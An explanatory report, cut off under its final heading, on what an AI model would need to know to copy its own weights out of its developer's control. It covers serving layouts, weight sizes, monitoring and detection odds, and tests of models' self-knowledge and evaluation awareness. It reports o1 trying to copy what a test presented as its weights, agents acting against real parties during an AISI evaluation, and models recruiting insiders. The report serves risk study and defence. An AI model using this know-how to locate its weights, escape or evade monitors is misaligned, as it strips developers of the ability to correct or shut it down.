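# What an AI model would need to know to find and copy out its own weights

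## Where a model's weights are and what copying them out would mean

Self-exfiltration means that an AI model copies its own weights to a machine outside its developer's control. The weights are the numbers that make up the model. Training sets them, and they then stay the same while the model answers requests. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without the safeguards the developer puts around it. AI companies, government institutes and independent researchers study self-exfiltration as one way people could lose control of an advanced system.

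A model that tried to copy out its own weights would need some knowledge of its circumstances: which model it is, where its weights are, which machines they run on, who can reach them, and who is watching. This report calls this "self-locating knowledge". It is part of situational awareness, a model's wider ability to know what it is and what circumstances it is in, including whether someone is testing it. Here, "know" means only that the information is available to the model, either in its weights from training or in the text it is working from. How much a model could find out by exploring its environment depends on how its developer has set up the machines.

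### One request, three machines

When a customer asks a hosted coding agent why a program fails its tests, three computers share the job in the standard layout. Redwood Research's *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research* describes this layout step by step.

The customer's message goes first to the harness, the software that turns a model's text into actions. The harness puts together everything the model will work from: the task, the developer's standing instructions, and perhaps some documents it has looked up. It sends this text to the inference server, the machine that holds the weights in the memory of its graphics processors (GPUs) and computes the model's outputs. The server then sends the model's reply back to the harness as text.

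If the reply contains a command to run the tests, the harness extracts it. A safety check fits naturally here. A second, more trusted model can assess the command, and the harness can then run it, hold it for a human or discard it. If the command passes, the harness forwards it to the sandbox, a restricted environment that is normally on yet another machine. The sandbox runs the command and returns the output. The harness adds that output to the text and calls the inference server again, repeating this loop until the task ends.

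Some tasks also need a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves a right of access, for instance to a private code repository. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post about the company's hosted agent service, describes a first version in which the harness, activity log and sandbox shared one container with the credentials, so code that the model wrote ran beside them. Anthropic then moved the harness out and put the tokens where code in the sandbox cannot reach them. Egress is the traffic that leaves a network. Egress from the data centre includes the answer the customer receives and any file that a program inside it uploads to the internet.

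The model's command ran in the sandbox, while the weights stayed on the inference server. A command that listed every file on the disk would therefore list the sandbox's files, such as the customer's code, some tools and a few settings, but not the weights. Computing a reply also doesn't reveal the server's address or file paths, which are not part of the model's input unless somebody writes them there.

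Redwood Research objects for this reason to the common phrase "the machine that the AI agent is running on", which could mean any of the three. Its example is a Claude agent on a laptop. Anthropic's data centre has the weights and does the inference, but the agent's commands run on the laptop, which has no access to that data centre, so the agent has no advantage over any other outsider.

Redwood Research considers it almost certain that the three functions run on logically separate computers, but only probable that the machines are physically separate. It bases this on common practice among developers and evaluators. Anthropic's post confirms the split between harness and sandbox for one product, but elsewhere outsiders mostly infer it. After an OpenAI model got out of a test environment in 2026, participants in the forum thread *But have the weights left the server* argued that the weights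 had probably stayed on other, better guarded machines, though one of them conceded that the separate servers were "only a guess". It is a good guess, but because the separation is unconfirmed, an escape from a sandbox doesn't by itself show whether the weights got out or stayed behind.

### Three settings

Most people use the leading models as closed models through an API, an interface through which programs send requests and get answers. The developer keeps the weights. The sandbox may be on a customer's laptop, in the customer's cloud account or in a container that the developer hosts, but searching the disk in any of these places would not normally turn up the model. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for protecting weights in GPU memory, contrasts training, which tends to happen on tightly controlled, purpose-built clusters, with inference, which developers spread over rented processors, shared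 data centres and distant regions. Many copies of the same weights are in use at once, and an ordinary request does not identify which copy is computing the reply.

By contrast, an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, can run where it has access to its own weights. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran agents built on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The container that served the model also ran the harness and the agent's commands, so the agent could read the weights as files on disk. The study also tested Claude and GPT models over their APIs. Those models could not transfer their own weights, which stayed with Anthropic and OpenAI, so the researchers gave them a Qwen model's weights to copy instead, a similar task except that they were not copying themselves.

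The third setting, a model working inside the company that made it, is the hardest to classify. In Redwood Research's extended design, the user is an employee, and the agent does AI research and can consult the company's chat, wikis and code. The weights would still sit on a shared inference service, because pooling everyone's queries uses the hardware better, nobody has to run a local server, and the company can monitor the agent's requests. Some research needs direct access to weights, though, and the company would then have to put them on the machine where the agent runs code. Depending on the project, these could be the agent's own weights or another model's. Even without that access, an internal agent can read far more about the company's systems than one on a customer's laptop, and it may contribute code that employees later deploy on the other machines.

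### How large the weights are

The size of a model on disk is roughly the number of parameters (the individual learned numbers) times the bytes each one occupies. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the largest model that Air and colleagues had agents copy, has 122 billion parameters. Stored at 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, it comes to

122,000,000,000 × 1 byte = 122 gigabytes (GB).

The researchers measured the weights at about 119 GB. The model ran on two GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, enough for an 8-bit copy but not a 16-bit one. The "A10B" in the name means that only 10 billion parameters are active for any one token, or fragment of a word. Different tokens use different parameters, so a full copy needs all 122 billion.

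Precision considerably changes the total size of the weights. The table compares the simple product of parameter count and bytes per parameter with reported sizes. The reported sizes for the 16-bit and 4-bit versions come from a user's post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Qwen3.5-122B-A10B NVFP4 Quantized for DGX Spark*. The hardware requirements come from the guide *Qwen3.5 122B A10B* by vLLM, which is a widely used program for serving models.

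| Bits per parameter | Parameters × bytes | Reported size | GPUs required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 244 GB | about 234 GB | 4 H200 or 8 H100 |
| 8 | 122 GB | about 119 GB | 2 H200 or 4 H100 |
| 4 | 61 GB | 75.6 GB | one with 80 GB |

The 4-bit file is larger than the number of parameters multiplied by four bits, probably because such conversions leave part of the model at higher precision. When NVIDIA made its own 4-bit version, it converted only the linear operations inside the model's transformer blocks.

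A model with a trillion parameters takes up one terabyte at 8 bits per parameter and two at 16, and the weights of frontier models run to terabytes. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume that an average user of a text service generates ten pages of 500 words a day. At about six bytes a word, that is 30 kilobytes, so one terabyte equals a day's text from about 33 million such users. Because weights are so much larger than text, egress limits, which cap how much data may leave a network in a given time, appeal to defenders such as Anthropic. Anthropic describes early controls of this kind in *Activating ASL3 protections*. Compression, however, can reduce the amount of data a thief has to move.

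A model would also need a suitable machine to send the weights to. Because of their size, a copy is of little use on a machine without enough disk space to store it or the GPUs to run it.

### What counts as self-exfiltration

Most writing on the security of weights concerns theft by people. Brown and colleagues consider a well-resourced hacking group that has already broken into the model server and wants the weights themselves rather than an imitation trained on the model's answers. RAND, a research organisation that published a study of weight security in 2024, calls the weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work because they are the combined result of its spending on data, algorithms and computing. Weights are also easier to guard than most secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can gather its weights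 on a few secured servers, whereas research know-how is scattered over code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

Much of that protection, such as an egress limit that stops large files from leaving, works no matter who starts the transfer. Self-exfiltration differs from other theft in that the model itself carries out the copying or brings it about. The distinction can be unclear, since a person might instruct a model to copy itself out, or a model might persuade an employee to do it.

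Replication is a broader term for setting up a working copy of a model on another machine, whether or not the weights were secret. When Air and colleagues' agents copied a Qwen model, nothing confidential left anyone's network, and in some runs the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public repository. Such experiments test whether a model can move and install a very large set of files, but not whether it could find and reach files that a company is hiding from it.

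In a rogue internal deployment, an unauthorised or unmonitored instance of the model runs on its developer's own machines. The weights stay where they are, so an egress limit would not stop it, and the model would need to know about the company's internal systems but not about any outside destination. Wiblin (2026) recounts that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had a tester spend three weeks inside Anthropic working out how a model might do this without being caught. *But have the weights left the server* describes a related case, in which a harness on an outside machine keeps calling the developer's inference servers with valid credentials. The developer could end that access by revoking the credentials, but it could not cut off someone who had the weights.

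### Leike's argument about control

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, focused on that difference in a 2023 post, *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability*. At the time, developers were building tests for many dangerous abilities, including persuasion, hacking and help with biological weapons. Leike thought the most important question for the risk from misaligned models, those that do not follow their developers' intent, was whether a model could steal its own weights and copy them to a server that the model's owner does not control.

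A developer controls a model if it can take the model down, restrict access to it, move it or delete it. While that holds, an accident or misuse may do harm, but once the developer notices, it can stop the model and limit the harm. If the model is running on someone else's server, the developer can only appeal to whoever runs that server, who may refuse or not answer. Legal ownership of the model does not help much. The developer also cannot easily undo the loss, because copies and backups take little effort to make and finding every one is very hard.

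As long as a model cannot exfiltrate itself, its developer has room to correct other mistakes. Once the model can, safety depends on it not seriously trying, and Leike held that the developer must then prove that the model is aligned.

His rule of thumb for control, whether the model is "running on your servers", must be read loosely to cover companies that serve their models from rented hardware. The power to shut the model down is a better test, and it is the one his argument uses. He thought an escaped model would probably lack the computing power and research skill to build better successors, so it would fall behind newer systems and might end up paying its cloud bills through crime. He expected this to cause chaos and harm, but not necessarily catastrophe.

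Leike ranked the other abilities by whether they help a model get out or only make matters worse afterwards. He put skill at replicating in the second group and doubted that it was very relevant for a properly secured model. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic has since dropped autonomous replication from the capability thresholds that trigger its stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI no longer makes releases depend on it. Leike also put highly developed situational awareness in the second group. He wrote that a model has to know that it is a language model and that inference code is running it, but that it doesn't need to know its parameter count, whether it is in training or in use, or what else goes on at the company. His lists of what a model must know and what it can do without don't include where the weights are or who guards them.

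## The argument: which facts a model would need, and which it could find out

Leike's lists leave out where the weights are, and the routes he had in mind help explain why. *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* gives at least three. A model could persuade an employee to copy the weights out, trick an employee into doing it, or exploit security flaws in the infrastructure that runs it. An employee who can copy the weights already knows where they are and has permission to read them, so a model that works through that person needs to know little more than whom to approach. A model that attacks the infrastructure itself has to start with facts such as the location of the weights, or find them out.

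### Facts about the world and facts about oneself

A model can have read a great deal about AI companies without connecting any of it to itself. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, illustrate this with an example from philosophy. Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads a newspaper story about the actor Brad Pitt. He now knows several facts about Brad Pitt, but not that he is Brad Pitt. If he reads that the actor must take a daily medicine, he won't look for it until it occurs to him that the story may be about him. In the same way, a model could have detailed information about how a company runs its models and make no use of it because it doesn't know that it is one of those models.

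Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a study of whether models might fake good behaviour in training to gain power later, also separates general information from self-locating information. Carlsmith expected advanced models to absorb huge amounts of general information. He was less sure that they would gain self-locating information, though he thought assistants that have to know the time, the user and their own abilities would do so by default. Models get most of their general knowledge from pretraining, in which they learn to predict human-written text. Berglund and colleagues note that pretraining does not reward a model for accurate statements about itself, whereas later fine-tuning does.

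In a footnote to *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith tells any language model that might be trying to predict his sentence that it is in training at OpenAI, on a certain server in Microsoft's cloud. He then admits that he made this up and that the model might be Google's. Even an accurate sentence of this kind would describe only one model, while many companies' models train on the same web pages.

Besides its training data, a model could learn a fact from four sources: the prompt, which is the text the harness gives it; the machines it can reach and explore; the developer's own code and documents, if it works on them; and people who tell it things. How useful each source is depends on the fact. Below, a "wrong belief" means false or outdated information that the model acts on.

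### Seven kinds of fact

The easiest fact for a model to learn is which model it is. Developers often put the name in the prompt, and fine-tuning teaches models to answer that they are, say, GPT-4 from OpenAI. The exact version is harder to learn, because one name can cover several checkpoints, or saved versions. After its first tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, received a newer checkpoint with the same name and found it better at cyberattacks. A name learnt in training also goes out of date if the developer trains the model further and releases the result under a different name. The consequences of a mistake are modest, because the model would still copy out a related model. That might not serve its purpose, but the developer would still have lost a secret model.

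A developer can keep some copies of the weights in long-term storage and load others onto inference servers, so where the weights are is two facts. Published material gives at most a general picture of either. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a model whose training data held enough about OpenAI to infer some plausible properties of a model that OpenAI hosts, but finding the right machine would take much more specific information. Better sources are the developer's serving code and configuration, if the model works on them, or an employee who mentions the location. This information can go out of date quickly because companies move models between clusters and replace machines. A model with old information would risk discovery by searching in the wrong place.

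Exploration helps more with learning how the sandbox relates to the machines that hold the model's weights, because the model runs commands in the sandbox and the results give some evidence of what it contains and can reach. Developers also publish descriptions of their layouts. Layouts change less often than locations, but Anthropic did move its harness out of the container it had shared with the sandbox, so a model that had learnt the earlier layout would be wrong about the current one. The most likely mistake is to confuse the sandbox with the machine that holds the model. The model might then search a disk that never contained its weights, or get out of the sandbox and be no nearer to them.

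Knowledge of which people and accounts have access may go out of date fastest, because employees change teams, administrators withdraw permissions and tokens expire. Public profiles show who works at a company and roughly on what, but the list of people who may read the weights is internal, and an agent would need the company's chat, documents or code to work it out. Leike pointed out that self-exfiltration could get easier as more employees have direct access. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans for preventing severe harm, accordingly proposes limiting how many people can reach the weights on their own authority. It also mentions that a misaligned model might recruit a malicious person to help get its weights out. A helper inside the company could supply several of the other facts at once. But approaching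 the wrong person is a worse mistake than searching the wrong disk, because an employee can understand the request and report it.

What the developer monitors is the hardest fact for a model to learn by trying, because a silent alarm looks the same to the model as no alarm. Published research covers the general methods, but the details are in internal code and known to security staff, who can change them without notice and may try to hide them from the model. If the model guesses wrong about whether it is being watched, it either passes up an opportunity or gets caught. Shah and colleagues treat knowledge of the defences as a real advantage. For tests against human misuse, they suggest giving red teams, the testers who play the attacker, full knowledge of the protections to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might put in.

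Training data is most useful for learning how to run the weights elsewhere. Software for serving models and guides to the hardware it needs are public. Leike thought a model would only have to install and debug some stolen or open-source inference code. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, the security researcher Sella Nevo says that running a stolen model is cheap, usually less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens, but that a thief may need to know the exact architecture, which the weights do not always reveal. What a model has learnt about serving software should stay useful until its developer adopts a design that public software does not support. If the model got this wrong, nobody could run the copy until someone worked out the missing details, but there would be time to do that because the copy would already be out.

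Finally, the model would need to know whether the situation is real or a test. It might pick up clues from the prompt, from exploring, or from published descriptions of tests in its training data. This ability is usually called *evaluation awareness*. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) ties it to first-person knowledge, because the model must use what it knows about tests in general to act differently when it is being tested itself. Even a skilled model may be unable to tell, since Berglund and colleagues note that two stages of a model's development can be identical from the inside. The model would also have to work out the answer afresh each time.

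If a model mistakes a test for reality, it shows the developer what it would do, and no weights are lost. This may have happened with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. In results Willison quotes in *OpenAI o1 System Card*, o1 found staged memos describing it as misaligned and due for replacement, and in 2% of cases it tried to copy out what the test presented as its weights. If a model mistakes reality for a test, it may do harm that it would otherwise have avoided. In July 2026, agents in an AISI cyber evaluation acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* states that investigators could not be certain when the agents had understood that this was real.

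A model would need to know much less than this to form the intention. Carlsmith wrote that a model might not know which server it is on, or exactly how its training rewards it, and could still start scheming. It could decide that, whoever it is, it would achieve its goals better by performing well now and gaining more power and information later. Most of the seven classes matter for carrying out a plan, so a model's ignorance of them is not evidence that it lacks one.

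### Knowledge and access

A model that knows where its weights are stored would still need a valid credential or a fault in the permissions to read them, just as an employee may know which system holds the weights but have no permission to open it. A model can also have access without knowing much. The Qwen agents that Air and colleagues tested, for example, could read their own weights from the start.

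Research on weight theft often assumes that the attacker already has access. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) assumes that the attacker fully controls the inference server and can coordinate with someone outside, then examines how a defender could detect the weights leaving. This is a sensible worst case for designing a defence, but it provides no evidence on how hard it would be for a model to reach that position.

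Shah and colleagues treat a misaligned model as an untrusted insider, an idea from computer security. An insider knows a lot about the organisation, so the defence has to limit what the insider can do. They call for interfaces through which staff can do ordinary machine-learning work, so that fewer people can reach the weights on their own. An agent working under the account of someone restricted to these interfaces could know everything that person knows and still be unable to copy the weights.

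That holds only if the permissions work as intended, and AISI found that its own did not. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI staff spent two weeks using frontier models to look for faults in a test version of their research platform. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and had to reach information that a researcher should not be able to read. A fault that nobody had noticed let them reach other users' data in five steps. The engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review was unlikely to find it. One model found it using less than £150 of tokens.

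AISI has since fixed the fault. The agents had been told to look, and they were after researchers' data rather than weights. But they got in by learning something about the system that its owners did not know, so a developer can't rely only on its list of who has permission to determine who can get in.

The exercise also showed that reading code without testing it can mislead. When AISI had a model review the source code without touching the live system, the review produced more reports of serious faults than the other methods did. An experienced engineer found that many of these faults were less serious than the model suggested or not exploitable in practice. Some were deliberate trade-offs, and others were already handled elsewhere in the code. A model that had only read the code would have had a detailed picture of the platform, much of it wrong, and could have found out which parts were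 wrong only by testing them.

### Whether a capable agent can discover what it lacks

Little of this is in published text, which is the main reason to think that missing knowledge is a bottleneck. Anthropic has stated that exfiltration would require knowledge of its systems. A model that cannot learn this from training has to find it out during the attempt, and it may fail.

In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how much prior information helps an AI agent in a cyberattack. They built eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines in total. At the lowest level of information, the agent received only the address of an entry point. The next level added a map of the network, and the highest added known vulnerabilities and hints. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 running in the Codex harness, completed 31.7% of the tasks inside these networks, and 46.3% with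 more concrete hints. On separate web application tasks, hints raised its success rate from 16.1% to 33.0%.

So information increased success by about half in one setting and doubled it in the other. But some of that gain came from a list of known vulnerabilities, which spared the agent the skilled work of discovering them. A map is closer to what a model would need to know to find its weights, and the map alone might have helped much less.

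The same results can support the opposite view, that a capable agent finds out what it lacks. GPT-5.5 completed more than two-thirds as many network tasks without the extra hints as with them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives a stronger example, a simulated attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview could not finish AISI's other simulation, but the newer checkpoint completed both.

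Agents can therefore start without a map and succeed, and testers now expect them to. The attackers in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) also received an entry point but no internal map, diagram or credentials. Carlsmith made the more general point that the more sophisticated a model is, the harder it is to stop it inferring hidden facts from what it does know.

The best counterargument is that exploration leaves traces. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and agents were not penalised for actions that would have set off alerts, so they could explore freely. In some of the networks that Liu and colleagues built, which did have defences, the agents triggered honeypots (decoy systems that legitimate users have no reason to touch) and left other warning signals.

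An older simulation, CAGE Challenge 2, isolates the effect of prior knowledge more cleanly. It was a competition to build automatic defenders for a small simulated network. One scripted attacker began with knowledge of the network's structure, while another had to search each section for a way into the next. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) examined two of the leading defenders. The informed attacker moved sooner from the users' machines to the more valuable enterprise section. The defender that relied most on decoys had typically set out two or more of them by the time the exploring attacker got there. Across the experiments, decoys blocked up to 94% of the attempts that would have immediately given an attacker privileged control of a machine.

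*Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports the winning defender's scores in the first CAGE Challenge, an earlier competition that also had an informed attacker and an exploring one. Zero is a perfect score, and lower scores are worse. In runs of 30 steps, the attacker's knowledge made little difference, with the defender averaging −2.83 against the informed attacker and −2.66 against the explorer. In runs of 100 steps, the averages were −8.09 and −4.58. These attackers followed simple rules, and a language model would explore far more intelligently, so the size of the gap may not carry over. But having to search would probably still put a model at a disadvantage, because a defender can act while it searches.

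Traces help only if somebody notices them soon enough. In AISI's cloud exercise, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity as a security event. A more advanced system detected some of it, including repeated attempts to take on credentials. In the July incident, the agents' unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. AISI detected it on 28 July after noticing unusual traffic through general monitoring not designed for watching evaluations.

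The reply is also weaker against an agent that works for the developer. A customer's agent that probed the network around it would look out of place, but an agent that maintains the serving code may read where the weights are as part of its job, which would look normal to a monitor. It could learn much about the machines, the accounts and even the monitoring without making a suspicious request. It would leave an unusual trace only when it used that knowledge, for example by asking for permissions it did not need or by moving a very large file.

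### Six facts and five guesses

Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows how prior knowledge and discovery combine. Leave aside whether the situation is a test, and treat each of the other six classes as a single fact. Suppose the model knows each fact with probability 0.8, independently of the rest. The probability that it knows all six is

0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26.

If the model knows each of the six facts with probability 0.95, the probability that it knows them all is 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74. A slight improvement in how well informed it is can therefore take a fairly well-informed model from probably missing at least one fact to probably knowing all six.

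Now let the model guess, and suppose that each wrong guess has a 10% chance of detection. The probability that five wrong guesses all go unnoticed is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

Suppose also that the model finds each missing fact after exactly five wrong guesses. If *p* is the probability that it knew a given fact at the start, the probability that it ends up with that fact without being noticed is *p* + (1 − *p*) × 0.59. The probability that it ends up with all six facts without being noticed is this value raised to the sixth power.

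| Chance of knowing each fact at the start | Knows all six at the start | Gets all six unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4% |
| 0.8 | 26% | 60% |
| 0.95 | 74% | 88% |

With these numbers, a model that knows each fact with probability 0.8 more than doubles its chance of success if it can guess the facts it lacks. A model that knows none of the facts has to make thirty wrong guesses and nearly always gets caught. But if the chance of detection is 1% per guess instead of 10%, even that model avoids detection about 74% of the time. Much of the disagreement over whether prior knowledge matters is therefore about how good the monitoring is.

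The facts are probably not independent, because they share sources. One internal document or one talkative employee could supply several of them, and a model without such a source might lack them all. Suppose the model can read the company's documentation 70% of the time. When it can, it knows each fact with probability 0.95, and when it can't, with probability 0.45. Its overall chance of knowing any one fact is still 0.8, but its chance of knowing all six is about 52%, about twice the figure under independence.

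Other patterns of correlation could put the result anywhere between zero and 80%. If the model has a 95% chance of knowing each fact, the range is narrower. The six 5% chances of missing a fact add up to 30%, so the model knows all six between 70% and 95% of the time. Correlation therefore matters most for a model whose knowledge is patchy.

Detection is unlikely to be independent from one guess to the next either. If there is a 50% chance that the monitoring can't detect this kind of activity at all, and it otherwise catches each guess with probability 0.2, the average is still 10% per guess, but five guesses go unnoticed 66% of the time, compared with 59% if detection were independent. Repetition can also make detection more likely, since a string of failures looks more suspicious than a single one. If the chance of detection rises from 10% on the first guess to 30% on the fifth, in steps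 of five points, all five go unnoticed only 32% of the time.

Researchers who model the risk of AI-aided cyberattacks face the same problem. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) makes the success of each stage depend on the stage before it and on the AI system's benchmark scores, which account for some of the correlation between stages. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives estimates for the separate phases of a network takeover that multiply to 0.084, but its estimate for the whole attack by Mythos Preview, based on results from AISI's 32-step simulation, is 0.60, about seven times as high. Each phase's estimate already assumes that the earlier phases succeeded, so a false assumption of independence doesn't explain the gap, and its cause remains an open question. Small errors would be enough to produce it, since in a chain of six steps,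 estimates that are each 28% too low make the product about seven times too small.

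## Tests of what models know about themselves and how they act when told more

The example with six facts used invented probabilities. Researchers have measured how often models get a few such facts right, mainly which model they are and whether someone is testing them. Other experiments vary the information in the prompt about a model's situation and record how its behaviour changes.

### Naming the right model

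Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, expected models to do well if asked directly what they were, so they asked indirectly. They wrote 12 prompts that hid the question in a story, a hypothetical case or a picture, and a second AI system pressed for an answer with up to three follow-ups. They ran ten conversations per prompt with each of 16 models, but skipped three prompts for models that could not read images. Another system judged whether the model had claimed, in the first person, to be a model it was not.

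MiniMax-M2.5 got its own name wrong in 82% of its conversations and Qwen3.5-Plus in 74%, while GPT-5.4-Nano and Grok-4.1-fast almost never did. The rate was lower in newer versions, falling from 61% for Kimi-K2.5 to 11% for Kimi-K2.6, and from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus. Because the prompts were designed to cause mistakes, these figures overstate how often a model would get its own name wrong in ordinary work. *Just Ask* (2026), which used coding agents to get models to reveal their hidden instructions, found that 11 of 41 models claimed at some point to come from a different developer, and five of those named OpenAI.

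Training data is the likely cause. A company can train a model cheaply on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation, and some of those answers will contain the stronger model's name. The models named OpenAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic most often, which fits this explanation, but it is an inference from their answers rather than from the training data.

Models are worse at identifying their exact version than their family. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports 320 trials with four reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. The models gave the right family, such as Claude or Gemini, in 314 trials, but never gave their actual model names. A model that knows only its family might know to look for Claude's weights but be unable to tell which of several sets was its own.

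Models also do badly at recognising their own writing. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested whether models could tell which of ten models had written a text. Their accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing, and at most five of the models ever named themselves. When asked only whether they had written the text, most scored below the 90% that a model would get by always answering "no".

Yet a model's answers contain clues to its identity. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes a blind trial in which a scorer compared one-word answers from ten disguised models with stored profiles. The scorer identified all ten models from about 95 questions, and eight of them from the best twenty. Even when the prompt told 14 models that they were "Ava, a friendly assistant", or gave them another system prompt, the method identified them among 94 candidates at least 91% of the time. The tasks differ, but the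 contrast suggests that an outsider with reference profiles can identify a model better than the model can identify itself.

### Telling a test from real use

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, the newest from August 2025, on 14,381 questions covering 15 abilities. One task, called minimal self, has 1,456 two-choice questions about what kind of thing a model is, such as whether it needs three meals a day to live. Models averaged about 81% on this task, compared with 50% for guessing. A model could have all of this basic knowledge without knowing anything about its developer's machines.

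The stage-judgement task tests knowledge closer to what a model planning to copy itself out would need. It shows the model a piece of text and asks, for example, whether the text comes from pretraining, fine-tuning, testing or deployment. Guessing would score 27.8% on its 1,200 questions. On most of the benchmark's tasks, models closed between 22% and 46% of the gap between guessing and a perfect score. For stage judgement, that would mean an average score of roughly 44% to 61%. This is modest, but stage judgement was the only task on which the median model beat the engineers, doctoral students and high-school students who took a shorter version of the benchmark.

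Newer models are better at recognizing tests from longer transcripts. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of real chats and coding sessions. It scored them by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5. Scores ran from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three closed model families, the newest model scored highest.

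Some of what the models detected was style. In a side experiment, which model had written a real transcript explained about 11% of the variation in scores, and every judge rated transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The benchmark partly corrects for this. Models are also asked outright whether they are seeing a test, so the benchmark measures whether they can recognise one when prompted, not how often they would think of it unprompted.

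Even 0.89 is not accurate enough for a model to act on safely. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, it corresponds to labelling about 80% of tests and 80% of real situations correctly. Suppose that 99 out of every 100 apparent chances to copy out weights are staged. When the model judges that a chance is real, the probability that it is right is

(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.2) ≈ 0.04.

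A model that acted on every such judgement would be in a test 96% of the time. It could improve its odds of acting in a real case by acting only on the clearest ones, but it would then miss most of the real cases. Developers can lower those odds further by staging more tests.

Recognising a test does not determine how a model will respond to it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier findings on this. Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models' remarks about being tested have little effect on their behaviour. Nayan and colleagues found that the ability to recognise a test varies independently of the ability to act on that recognition.

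### Where a correct answer comes from

A model can get a fact about itself right because the fact was in its training data or its prompt, or because the model has some access to its own internal states. A test that only counts correct answers can't distinguish these sources. The source matters to a defender because a developer can quickly delete a line from a prompt, but has to retrain the model after removing something from its training data.

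The prompt is the easiest source of a model's answer to check. Testers can remove the fact from the prompt, or replace it with a false one, and see whether the answer changes. To find out whether an answer comes from public training data, they can ask another company's model the same question. If Gemini describes Anthropic's serving layout as accurately as Claude does, Claude's answer is not evidence of special self-knowledge. Questions about things that changed after training ended also help, since training can't have supplied the answers.

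Internal access would show up as a model predicting its own behaviour better than an outsider could. Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, gave 15 models three tasks of this kind, with a stated guessing baseline of 50% for each:

- **Word associations.** The model listed five words it associated with a target word. In a new session, it had to say which words from a set had been on its list. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, got 63% right.
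- **Refusals.** The model predicted whether it would answer each of about 1,000 requests, many of them for harmful information. In separate sessions, it received the request and then judged whether its response had answered it. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted correctly only 32% of the time.
- **Difficulty.** The model ranked four exam questions by how hard it would find them. Larger models ordered about 70% of the pairs correctly and smaller ones about 60%.

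Across all three tasks, o4-mini averaged 73% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 50%, although Gemini had the highest general ability of the models compared. Reasoning didn't help with the difficulty ranking. Four reasoning models averaged 68.3% and four comparable models without reasoning scored 68.7%, even though the reasoning models answered more of the exam questions correctly.

The 50% baseline is also too low for the association task. Most of the words offered had not been on the model's list, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored above 50%. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but the results give little sign that models of that generation could observe their own workings.

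A model's internal states can nevertheless contain information that its answers don't show. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to separate test prompts from real ones. Linear probes are simple classifiers that read the numbers inside a model as it processes text. The chosen probe reached an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random probe, 0.584 for a classifier that used only the prompt's length, and 0.598 for one that used only its special characters. The model was therefore representing something about tests beyond those crude cues.

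Better introspection might help a model work out which model it is or predict whether it would refuse a request, but it would not help the model find its weights, because computing a reply does not reveal where the server is.

These tests cover only two of the seven kinds of fact a model would need: which model it is and whether it is being tested. They don't cover where the weights are stored or run, how the sandbox relates to those machines, who has access, or what the developer monitors. The Situational Awareness Dataset, a 2024 benchmark that supplied several tasks in *AwarenessBench*, comes closer. Ezra and colleagues say it includes questions about a model's deployment environment, but *AwarenessBench* did not reuse those questions. Anthropic has separately tested whether models can guess weaknesses in its monitoring. The remaining kind of fact, how to run the weights elsewhere, is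 easier to test by having an agent do it, as Air and colleagues did.

### What models do with more information

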